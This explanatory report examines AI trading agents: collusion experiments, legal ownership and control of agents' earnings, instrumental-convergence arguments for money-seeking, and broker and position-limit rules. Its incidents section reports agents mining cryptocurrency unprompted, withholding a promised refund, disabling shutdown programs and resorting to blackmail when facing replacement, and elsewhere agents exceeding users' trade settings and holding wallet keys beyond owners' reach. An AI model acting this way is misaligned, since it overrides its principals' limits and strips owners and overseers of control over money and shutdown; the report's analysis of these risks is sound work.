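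At low noise, the rival did retaliate, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. Cheating still raised the cheater's profit, though only by about 1 per cent of a round's profit, and the profit score was 0.28. Dou and colleagues' own tests had found that no small change in strategy was profitable, although they accept that their programs do not meet the full theoretical standard for a stable cartel. Retaliation among simple algorithms therefore seems real, but its strength depends on the details of the set-up.

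Aaron Brown, who criticised Situational Awareness's use of leverage, objects to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asks how traders can have a secret agreement when the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. His objection is fair for the high-noise result, where each program is simply making a mistake, but weaker at low noise, where the threat of retaliation has the same effect as an agreement. Whether the law requires proof of intent is a separate question.

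### Language models in the same market

Language-model traders have shown no sign of this retaliation. Tran and Yu put a range of models into the trading market and told them to maximise their total profit, without mentioning competition or collusion. In 140 tests of how a rival responded to cheating, only two found a significant reaction, about as many as chance would produce. Models told to punish did react, so the test can detect punishment.

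Some models still looked like members of a cartel. In the share example, a lone trader would buy 10,000 shares, and each member of a two-trader cartel would buy 5,000. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, likewise cut its orders to about half when it had one rival. But it also traded about half when it had two rivals, whereas each member of a three-trader cartel would trade a third. It was following a rough rule about competition, and no trader was enforcing a cartel. GPT-5.5 was the only model to trade almost exactly the competitive amount in every case.

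The models' messages were also a poor guide to their behavior. When Tran and Yu let traders running Qwen3-8B send each other one message per round, about four fifths of the messages proposed acting together. No message threatened retaliation, and no trader responded when another cheated.

The results were different when models set prices. GPT-5.2 fully matched a rival's price cuts, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Small models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts. In four of nine training runs, this was enough to keep prices high when two copies of the model competed. Tran and Yu also list earlier reports of language models colluding in auctions, including *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), which examines sellers that can talk to each other.

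*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between the two kinds of AI in simulations of investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. Q-learning investors coordinated well, while language-model investors held more varied beliefs and coordinated less.

Language-model traders may still be able to collude. Tran and Yu tested mostly small models, and did not test agents with software tools or other companies' leading models. Stronger models may find strategies that these did not. So far, though, the evidence that AI traders learn to retaliate comes from Q-learning, which is a different kind of system from the language-model agents people use for trading.

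### One agent or many

Collusion can only increase the profit from an informational advantage that traders already have. The programs in the experiment knew exactly what each asset was worth, which no AI agent does. Even if two traders colluded perfectly, they would only split the $2,500 that one trader could make if nobody else had the information. An agent would therefore gain far more from knowing something its rivals do not than from colluding with them.

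Traders have more to gain from colluding when there are more of them. In the example, ten competing traders would make about $83 each, while ten in a perfect cartel would make $250 each. But collusion only works if everyone with the information holds back. Suppose two traders buy 5,000 shares each, and a third with the same information buys whatever amount earns it the most. The third also buys 5,000, and each makes $625, the same as if all three had fully competed. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, collusion weakened as the number of programs rose from four to nine.

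Agents built on the same popular model would be the most likely to hold back together. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview about an early version of the research, Dou and Goldstein linked the shared learning flaw to the common foundation models behind AI traders. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that markets can work well even when individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent, but the errors of agents that run the same model may not be.

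All of the agents' principals would then share any extra profit. A single agent could grow faster by trading more aggressively than the rest. In a noisy market, where the others would not retaliate, it could make $1,406 a round while they made less than their usual $1,250.

An agent could gain more from manipulation by acting alone. With enough money, it could push a price up without worrying that a partner would sell first. But it would have to pay for all the buying, and it would lose money if trend followers did not appear. Since it would need to be rich already, manipulation is a more plausible way to increase a fortune than to start one.

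## Who would own and control an agent's earnings

An AI agent's trading profits go into an account or wallet that somebody set up. Usually one person owns the money, decides what happens to it and can withdraw it. When an agent does the trading, different parties can hold these powers.

The legal owner is whoever a court would recognise as entitled to the money. Practical control means deciding what happens to it from day to day. The power to take money back means being able to remove it from the agent's reach without the agent's cooperation.

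Suppose a woman deposits $10,000 with a broker and lets an agent trade it. She owns the money, the agent controls it, and she can take it back by disconnecting the agent. If she loses her password, the broker can verify her identity and restore her access. If she instead puts the money into a cryptocurrency wallet that only the agent's software can open, she may still legally own it, but no broker can return it to her.

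The agent has practical control in all of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Legal owner | Who can take the money back |
|---|---|---|
| Brokerage account | The customer | The customer, the broker or a court |
| Company with a human owner | The company | The owner or a court |
| Company with no owner | The company | A court |
| Crypto wallet, with a copy of the key kept by a person | Usually the person who funded it | Anyone who has the key |
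| Crypto wallet, with the key held only by the agent's software | Usually the person who funded it | Possibly nobody |

### Accounts that people open for their agents

Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents in May. The customer opens a separate account, and the agent can spend only what the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

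In late September, Robinhood started offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*. A customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, which can include trading overnight while the customer sleeps. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time and can require it to ask before each trade. Roberts writes that customers opt into this approval step, but according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, it is on by default. Either way, customers can let the agent trade without asking them.

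Many owners will probably let their agents trade without approving each order. By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened agent accounts, and agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform, or about 200 per account. Some of these may be requests for information, since Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists price checks as well as orders that an agent can make. But even if only a tenth were orders, owners would have to approve an average of about 20 a day.

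An agent cannot open one of these accounts for itself. The customer must already have an ordinary individual account in good standing, and US brokers have to collect and verify each customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. These checks are mainly meant to prevent money laundering, but they also ensure that every account belongs to a known person or organisation.

The owner can take the money back, but not instantly. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that AI-driven strategies can move quickly and may be hard to stop in real time. If an agent loses $1,000 in ten seconds, disconnecting it protects only the money that is left. The customer accepts all the risk, although Roberts notes that legal liability for agents' mistakes is still unclear.

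Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, launched a similar service in June 2026. Agents using it can trade and make payments from either a separate portfolio or the customer's main account. *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* (*The Block*, 2026) lists spending limits among the features, but Coinbase said in its own announcement that limits on trade size and spending were coming "soon". A customer who connected an agent to her main account on the first day therefore gave it more freedom than Robinhood's design allows.

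The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that FINRA, which supervises US brokers, has warned that agents may act beyond what their users intended. The DX Research Group's agents did this when they traded more often than their users' settings allowed. Separate accounts limit the damage from such behaviour, and the customer still owns the profits.

### Companies without owners

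An agent can run a business from day to day under existing law. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires employees at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Legal scholars have asked whether a company could keep following an agent's decisions with no human owner.

In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that a program could control a company that has no owners. A limited liability company, or LLC, is a common US business form whose owners are called members. In Bayern's scheme, a founder creates an LLC with herself as the only member. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular program decides. She transfers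 the program and any equipment to the company, then resigns. The company now has no members, but it can still own property, sign contracts and go to court under the program's direction.

An LLC is supposed to have members, and under a model law that several states have adopted, it dissolves after 90 consecutive days without any. But the law also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Bayern concludes that the founder can override it in the agreement.

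Matthew Scherer disputes this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer's main legal argument is that an LLC stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also expects courts to reject a result that legislators clearly never intended.

Bayern replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that a definition does not override a law's working rules, and that New York's rules allow for periods when an LLC has no members. This is a good answer to the claim that a memberless LLC is impossible by definition, but it is less convincing as evidence that a court would accept a permanently memberless one, because a rule that covers the gap after an owner's death has a much narrower purpose.

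He also offers alternatives in which the company still formally has members. Two LLCs could own each other, or a company could have 1,000 scattered members and require 990 of them to approve any change. He concedes that keeping the founder as the only member is a weaker arrangement for the program, because she could normally rewrite the agreement and take the money.

One permissive state might be enough, since US states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Bayern (2019) concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies.

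LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's legal point in *Algorithmic Entities* and finds it alarming. A company would give an algorithm an identity under which it could trade, build up wealth and hide that no human was in charge. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, because nobody can imprison them. He doubts that governments could stop them, since companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, states compete for their registration fees, and US authorities often do not know who controls the companies they register. Congress tried to fix this last problem in 2021 by requiring most companies to report their beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

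A US rule that took effect in 2018 requires banks and brokers to identify anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that wants an account, and at least one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A memberless company might have no owner to name, but it would still need to name a person in charge. In a 2014 essay, before the rule existed, Bayern assumed that such a company could open a bank account.

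Even if Bayern is right about company law, money that a memberless company keeps in a bank is still subject to outside control. A court can order the bank to hand it over, and the state can try to dissolve the company. A trust has similar limits. A trustee could follow an agent's investment decisions, but the trustee is a person or company with legal duties, and a court can replace a trustee who neglects them.

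### What legislatures and courts have decided

Delaware, where more than two thirds of the largest US companies are registered, has drafted the most detailed plan for companies run by AI. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argued for it in July. John Nay runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. An artificial intelligence company, or AIC, would own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name while an AI agent directed its business.

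Stan (2026) explains in *Delaware AIC* that each AIC would have a single human or corporate member. That member would have to keep the company adequately funded, and could lose limited liability by failing to do so or by using the company for fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. AICs could operate only in a trial overseen by a committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice.

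Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in Fortune (2026) that legal form makes an agent accountable, because its victims have somebody to sue. LoPucki feared that legal form would help an algorithm avoid accountability. The two arguments concern different situations. A registered company with a known member and enough money is easier to hold responsible than a program with no legal form, but a company is harder to hold responsible if nobody can identify who controls it.

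How much an injured person can recover also depends on how much money the company has. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so owners can split a business among many of them. Suppose a trading business has $100,000 to cover any harm it causes. If its owner splits it into ten companies with $10,000 each, someone with a $100,000 claim against one of them can recover only $10,000. If all ten use the same model, a defect in it could also bankrupt them all at once.

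Jenkins (2026) objects to the liability shield itself, asking why anyone would want to protect the owners of a dangerous AI system, and reports that Ann Lipton, a law professor, doubts the shield would work. Stan notes a conflict of interest, because the official who would run the trial wrote the proposal with the head of a company developing it. Supporters can point to *How to Count AIs*, which proposes a similar company, owned by humans and run by AI, as a way to tie agents to accountable people.

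Delaware has not adopted any of this. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill. The draft, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need the votes of three fifths of each chamber to pass. In May, Argentina's President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill that would create a category for AI-operated companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

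Several US states have moved in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah that deny AI systems legal personhood. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill on AI consciousness in March 2026. In April, Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI from the definition of a natural person, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

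Such laws do not necessarily stop an agent from directing a company, because the legal person is the company, not the software. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes how several states had already changed their company law to accommodate businesses run by computer code. Utah and Tennessee have since passed laws that let blockchain software govern a company. But a bill considered by the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI from being a company officer and from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts. Fox News reports that an Ohio bill would stop AI from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as an executive. Depending on its wording, a ban on managing bank accounts might also affect ordinary customers who let an agent handle their money.

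Courts have mostly ruled on narrower questions. US appeals courts have ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law or the sole author of a copyrighted work. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. No US court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, so Bayern's argument remains untested.

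### Money that belongs to whoever has the key

A cryptocurrency key is a long secret number. The network accepts a payment if it is signed with the right key, and does not check whether the sender is a person. In self-custody, the user keeps the key instead of leaving it with an exchange such as Coinbase. Bayern saw that a program that kept its own key could receive and spend money without a bank, and he called this becoming "independently wealthy".

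An agent that holds the key to a wallet shares control of the money with anyone who has a copy, including a thief who steals one. An owner who keeps a copy can move the money at any time, and some wallets let the owner set a daily limit or require a second key for large payments. These are simple ways to stay in control, but the owner has to set them up before handing over the money.

The hardest case is when an agent's key exists only in protected hardware that even the company running the server cannot read. The company could still switch the agent off, but then no one could move the money. Bayern suggests that a court could enforce a judgment by seizing a program's keys, but this works only if someone can access them.

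Much of the money on blockchains is in stablecoins, tokens that their issuers promise to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze the tokens at any address. A US law of July 2025 requires the issuers it licenses to be able to do this. If an issuer freezes an agent's $50,000, the wallet still shows the balance, but the agent cannot spend it. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that can freeze them, but their prices can fall by half in a few months, which is a serious risk for an agent with bills in dollars.

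Identity checks apply again when somebody converts cryptocurrency into money in a bank. Regulated exchanges and banks have to identify their customers. A program has no identity to verify, so a person or company has to be the customer, and the dollars arrive in that customer's account. From then on, the customer, the bank and the courts can take the money from the agent. Coinbase also monitors agents' payments for suspicious activity, as it does other payments.

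The same checks limit what an agent can trade. Stockbrokers, futures brokers and the US prediction market Kalshi must all verify who their customers are, and the largest profits come from markets like these. Even traders who exploit price gaps between conventional crypto exchanges and blockchains need accounts at the conventional exchanges.

### Why an agent might seek money

So far, a person has always decided how much money to give the agent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a capable agent would try to get more money whatever its goal was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name instrumental convergence.

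Suppose an agent's only goal is to forecast shipping delays accurately. It wouldn't value money for its own sake, but money could buy satellite images, faster computers and expert advice, all of which would improve the forecasts. An agent that wanted to cure a disease or win at chess could also use money. An agent that plans well enough to see this has a reason to acquire money and to prevent anyone from taking it away. Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), proving that in many simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open.

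The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the argument with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that left less to chance, preserved its desires and gave it more choices later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because money often gives an agent more choices later.

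Another objection is that most tasks have an end. An agent told to buy $200 of Ford shares has finished when it owns them, and another million dollars would not help. Trying to get the million would also carry risks, such as being caught and switched off. Developers also choose goals deliberately, training models to follow instructions and respect the law, and today's language models do not pursue any single goal very consistently. The argument therefore applies best to a highly capable agent with an open-ended goal and few other constraints.

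A trading agent's principal may well give it an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible. The agent then needs no hidden motive to accumulate capital. Whether it has a reason to keep the money from its principal depends on how the principal measures success.

Suppose an agent manages $100,000, earns 30 per cent a year and learns that its owner plans to withdraw $50,000 at the start of the year.

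| What the agent tries to maximise | Without the withdrawal | With the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Balance at the end of the year | $130,000 | $65,000 |
| Balance plus money withdrawn | $130,000 | $115,000 |
| Percentage return | 30% | 30% |

An agent that maximises its balance has a strong reason to prevent its principal from withdrawing money. Counting withdrawn money towards the agent's results removes most of that reason, and judging the agent on its percentage return removes the rest. A careful principal can therefore avoid much of the problem, at least if the agent pursues the goal it was given.

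### Tests and incidents

The most relevant known incident happened during training. *Let It Flow*, a paper first posted in December 2025 by a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent that used some of its training computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining earns coins in return for computing work. The researchers wrote that no prompt had included instructions to mine, and that they found out partly through security alerts.

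This looks like the behaviour Omohundro predicted, but it is one case, and it does not show that the agent had a plan for the money. The agent might have discovered mining by chance while trying out commands, and its training might have failed to discourage the mining.

Tests in which AI models ran businesses show how much their instructions matter. Early in 2026, the start-up Andon Labs told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance of a simulated vending business. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. When an earlier Claude model ran a real shop in Anthropic's office in 2025, it gave customers discounts and lost money.

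An agent would have to keep running to hold money for long, and other experiments have tested whether models resist being shut down or replaced. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some OpenAI models disabled a shutdown program so they could finish a set of maths problems, though much less often when clearly told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional office when they learned they were about to be replaced. The researchers designed that scenario to leave the models few other options, so it is weak evidence of how often a trading agent would do anything similar.

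None of these agents built up a fortune and kept it from its owner. Together, the cases make it plausible that an agent would sometimes take or withhold money without permission, particularly after being told to put profit first. They are much weaker evidence that an agent would do so consistently for months.

### Leaving a profitable agent in charge

An agent might gain control of money without resisting anyone. Its owner may simply stop supervising it because it earns well.

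If an agent makes $20,000 a month on $1 million, pausing it for a two-week review costs the owner about $10,000 in lost profit. The owner may consider that a sensible precaution in the first month but a waste after two good years, and by then may also have switched off the approval step and stopped reading the notifications. Coinbase encourages this attitude in its announcement with the phrase "Set it and forget it", though its example is only a recurring $20 purchase of ether.

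Taking control back from an agent becomes more expensive over time. Brian Kelly's agents at Bracket22 cost less than a hundredth as much as his previous fund did. If a fund like his also let its agents make the final decisions, it might not be able to afford the people it would need to make those decisions again. Selling what the agent has bought can also be expensive. By the square-root rule, if a share trades $100 million a day and has a daily volatility of 2 per cent, selling $100 million of it pushes the price down by about 2 per cent.

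Managers may also feel they have little choice but to leave some decisions unchecked, because a firm that checks every one may lose business to a competitor that does not. In a large firm, it may be unclear who has the authority and the knowledge to stop a profitable system.

The main objection is that an agent has no independent resources as long as its owner can withdraw the money, even if nobody supervises it closely. Owners also like to spend their profits, and they are reminded that the money is theirs each time they withdraw some. Renaissance, for example, regularly paid out its Medallion fund's profits. Most agents in public trials have lost money, which gives their owners a good reason to switch them off.

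This objection is convincing for brokerage accounts, where neglect leads to poor supervision and perhaps large losses, but not to independence. It is less convincing for self-custody. When a brokerage customer dies, the broker transfers the account to her heirs. But if she leaves behind a running agent that has the only key to a wallet, her heirs may own the money without being able to reach it. The agent could go on trading for as long as it could pay its bills, and it would have independent resources even though nobody had planned it.

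Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that granting AI systems personhood would be disastrous, and their recommendations include keeping natural persons in control. Laws on personhood would do little about an agent that builds up capital by trading, because its owner would still legally own the money.

### The bills an agent has to pay

An agent can use its money only while it has a computer to run on, so it has to keep paying for a server, market data and the model that makes its decisions. At the prices in the DX trial, the model alone could cost thousands of dollars a year.

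Each of an agent's suppliers can cut it off. If the agent uses a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, such as Claude or GPT, the developer can close its account. An agent that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, doesn't depend on the developer, but it needs more computing power to run the model and so depends more heavily on whoever owns the hardware. A broker or exchange can also stop the agent from trading, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze the money it uses to pay.

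In *RepliBench* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested some of the skills an agent would need to survive without help. The best models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies of themselves that would keep running reliably. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are much better at long computing tasks, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

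A supplier has to notice a problem before it can act. An agent that pays on time and causes no complaints looks like any other customer, so the supplier has little commercial reason to investigate. Cutting the agent off also does not return any money to its owner. A broker can return the money, but a cloud company usually cannot unless it can recover the key.

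## Broker checks, position limits and margin

A broker can reject an agent's order before it reaches the market, and US and European rules require it to have systems that do so. It can also close the agent's account after something goes wrong. Other rules limit how large a position one trader may build and how much of it the trader may pay for with borrowed money. Hardly any of these rules mention AI, and most apply the same way whether a person or a program makes the decisions.

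### Checks before an order reaches the exchange

Only members and subscribers can send orders directly to a US stock exchange, so most people trade through a broker. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, makes the broker responsible for every order sent through its connection. The SEC adopted the rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires the broker to reject any order that would take a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use the connection, and the broker's surveillance staff must get an immediate report of every trade.

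Suppose an agent has $10,000 in its account and the broker has set its limit at the same amount. The agent means to buy 400 shares at $20.15, for $8,060, but misreads its instructions and orders 4,000, for $80,600. The broker's computer rejects the order because it exceeds the limit. If the agent sends the correct order ten times in one second, the check for duplicates should stop most of the copies.

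The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", though it may delegate some checks to another registered broker. This matters because an agent may overstep its user's settings, as agents in the DX trial often did. A limit on the broker's own computers applies whatever the agent decides, and the agent cannot change it without breaking into the broker's systems.

The checks can fail if a broker builds them badly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the market access rule, after finding that the firm's controls could not stop orders that exceeded its own capital limits.

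The rule is meant to contain errors and protect brokers from losses, so it does little to slow an agent that trades well. If the agent turns $10,000 into $1 million, the broker can raise its limit a hundredfold and has a commercial reason to do so.

The largest trading firms are registered brokers themselves and run their own checks. The Market Access Rule requires them to review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply. An AI agent could not easily take this route without people. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page lists a notice on another rule, which requires staff to register if they design or significantly modify trading algorithms. An agent that rewrites its own strategy cannot register, so the duty would probably fall on whoever supervises it.

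### Testing and kill switches in Europe

The European Union regulates the trading program more directly. Its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. This definition covers an AI agent. Article 17 requires investment firms that trade this way to have effective risk controls, test and monitor their systems, and report their algorithmic trading to their regulator.

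A technical standard called RTS 6 sets out the details. Before an algorithm starts trading, the firm must test it away from the live market and get approval from a person chosen by senior management. The firm must then introduce it cautiously, with limits such as how many instruments it trades and how large its orders are. While the algorithm runs, the firm must cap the value of each order and the number of messages sent, and the firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

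RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every exchange. This would stop an agent from buying more, but somebody would still have to sell what it had already bought.

Substantial changes to an algorithm need fresh testing and approval. This rule suits a fixed-rule program better than a language-model agent, which may respond differently to the same news each time. The model's developer may also update it without the trading firm changing any code. On a strict reading, an EU firm could not let an agent substantially rewrite its strategy every night unless a person approved each new version.

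The duties fall on investment firms. A private person whose agent trades through an ordinary broker's app is not usually an investment firm, so she would not have to test her agent. A broker that gives her direct electronic access to an exchange must check that she is suitable and set limits on her trading.

US futures rules are much looser. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and most US prediction markets, proposed requiring some algorithmic traders to register and keep their source code available for inspection. Trading firms objected strongly to the source code requirement. In 2020 the CFTC dropped the plan and adopted three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent and limit disruption from electronic trading, put every electronic order through risk checks, and promptly report any significant disruption to the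 CFTC.

These principles apply equally to AI agents and other electronic traders. The exchange is responsible for checking orders, but it usually knows far less than a broker about the person behind them.

### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA has written more about AI agents than most financial regulators, but it has mainly given advice. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns brokers that agents' chains of reasoning can be hard to audit, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets. FINRA describes its existing rules as technologically neutral, so a broker has to supervise its business properly whether it uses people, simple programs or AI.

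In January, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, published *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post listing the kinds of agents that brokers were beginning to explore. One was the "trade execution agent", which analyses markets, develops strategies and carries out trades. Ruppert said the post created no new requirements, and InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* confirmed that no formal rule changes had followed.

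FINRA became more cautious during the year. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists the safeguards suggested in FINRA's report for 2027, which came out on 7 December 2026. Firms should give agents narrow access to their systems, and none to those for trading, payments or changing accounts. They should also keep detailed logs and decide clearly who can shut an agent down. A quarter of FINRA's members now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

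A broker that followed this advice strictly could not use a trade execution agent. But the advice is not binding, and it seems to concern agents that brokers use in their own business, whereas the agents that Robinhood's customers connect act for the customers.

On 23 June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC what protections exist when brokers let AI agents trade for small investors. They also asked whether existing law is sufficient, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). They requested a reply by 31 July and urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal on brokers' use of predictive technology, which it withdrew in 2025 (Foster and Sherman, 2026). LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reports that the SEC and the CFTC are both working on frameworks for AI.

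### How large a futures position may be

A position limit is a cap, set by law or by an exchange, on the size of the position one trader may hold in a contract. Federal limits are mainly meant to prevent a trader from cornering a market. Suppose warehouses hold 24 million bushels of corn that sellers could deliver under a futures contract, and one buyer has contracts for 30 million. Some sellers cannot find enough corn to deliver, so they have to buy their way out of the contracts at whatever price the buyer demands.

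The danger is greatest just before delivery, when sellers have little time to bring in more corn, so the limits are tightest in the spot month. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on Positions* (2018) defines the spot month as starting when trading closes on the day before sellers can first give notice of delivery.

The CFTC rewrote its position limits in 2020. They now cover 25 main contracts on farm products, metals and energy, and contracts closely linked to them. The spot-month limit can be at most a quarter of the estimated supply available for delivery. In the example, that is 6 million bushels, or 1,200 contracts of 5,000 bushels each, which is also the limit the 2020 rule set for corn.

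Corn and eight other farm contracts also have a federal limit outside the spot month. It is generally 10 per cent of the first 50,000 contracts of open interest (the number of contracts outstanding) plus 2.5 per cent of the rest. For corn, with 2.16 million contracts outstanding, the formula gives 5,000 + 52,750, or about 57,800, which is the limit in the 2020 rule. For the other 16 contracts, including gold and crude oil, exchanges set their own limits or accountability levels outside the spot month. Above an accountability level, an exchange may question a trader or order her to stop adding to her position.

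Businesses that deal in the physical product can get an exemption from position limits for hedging. A grain company with 10 million bushels in its silos may want to sell 2,000 futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in price. It can exceed the 1,200-contract limit because a gain on its grain would roughly offset any loss on the futures. An AI agent that trades only on its price forecasts would not qualify. If the agent traded for the grain company to reduce the company's risk, the company could qualify.

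### Shares, event contracts and crypto

The US sets no general limit on how much of a company's ordinary shares one person may own. A buyer with enough money can buy the whole company if the other owners want to sell, though she may have to disclose a very large holding or get approval from competition authorities. Traders usually stop long before that because their own purchases push up the price. Exchanges do limit positions in options on shares.

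The prediction market Kalshi's *Rulebook Amendment Regarding Position Limits* (2023) describes a $25,000 limit on every contract, which the exchange was about to change. In November 2024 Kalshi moved to accountability levels, arguing that fixed limits could distort prices and that other event-contract exchanges had already made the same change. Under its *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (2024), the level applies to the most a member could lose on a position, and the exchange may restrict a member who exceeds it. Market makers can have higher levels.

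The terms of one Kalshi contract on a political appointment set the level at $25,000 per strike for each member. A strike is one version of a question, so whether the temperature will pass 30°C is one strike and whether it will pass 31°C is another. If the temperature contract had the same terms, an agent could buy about 41,700 contracts at 60 cents before reaching the level. With the earlier example's edge of 2.32 cents per contract, it would expect to make about $970 if that many were for sale at that price. It could also put $25,000 into each of nine other temperature thresholds, although all ten bets would depend on much the same forecast.

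In a notice on prediction markets in the Federal Register (2026), the CFTC asked how exchanges should add up positions in similar event contracts. The question has become more pressing because exchanges certified about 1,600 new event contracts in 2025, compared with an average of five a year from 2006 to 2020. An agent that could earn $970 on each of the 1,600 would make about $1.5 million without exceeding the accountability level in any of them, though most event contracts are far too thinly traded for that.

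Bitcoin and ether futures are not among the 25 contracts with federal position limits, so US exchanges set their own limits. Crypto exchanges outside the United States often reduce the maximum leverage as a trader's position grows, which works as a soft limit. On a decentralised exchange such as Hyperliquid, one trader can open many wallets, and the exchange cannot reliably tell that they belong to the same trader. Its limits on a single account therefore do little to constrain an agent that uses several.

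### One model and thousands of owners

To stop traders from avoiding position limits by opening more accounts, the CFTC aggregates accounts, treating connected positions as one. According to Monson and Liabo (2017), in *CFTC Adopts Amended Position Limit Aggregation Rules*, a trader must count every account whose trading she controls and every account or fund in which she owns at least 10 per cent. She must also include the positions of anyone she trades with under an agreement, even an unspoken one.

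Under this test, 1,000 agents run by one company share one limit, because the company owns all the accounts. Putting each agent in a separate subsidiary does not by itself give it a separate limit, because the parent owns more than 10 per cent of each subsidiary.

A parent can get an exemption for a subsidiary that trades independently. Among other things, neither may know about the other's trading decisions, and they must use separately developed trading systems. The CFTC set these conditions in 2016 with human traders and ordinary software in mind. Two subsidiaries that used the same AI model would have difficulty meeting the second condition, even if their agents never communicated.

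The answer is different if thousands of people each let a copy of the same model trade their own money. No one owns 10 per cent of the accounts, and copies that separately decide to buy the same contract on the same day have not made an agreement. An AI model is not a person in law, so it cannot be the one controlling the accounts. A developer that only supplies a model for customers to instruct does not control them either, though it might if it sold a managed service that chose the trades.

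The 2016 rule requires aggregation of accounts with "substantially identical" trading strategies, but only when one person holds or controls more than one of them, so it may not cover this case. According to the National Law Review, under relief first granted some years ago, CFTC staff apply the requirement only when someone deliberately uses several accounts to get around the limits. In 2025 the staff extended that relief until a future rule on the subject takes effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief* (2025).

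Thousands of owners could therefore hold a very large position between them without anyone breaking a limit. The number of agent accounts at Robinhood roughly doubled over the summer, from the 70,000 that The Information reported for early July. If 150,000 agents each bought one corn contract, together they would hold 2.6 times as much as the CFTC allows a single trader. That many agents are unlikely to make the same choice, but it could happen. In the DX trial, almost half of the active agents once bought the same coin within an hour.

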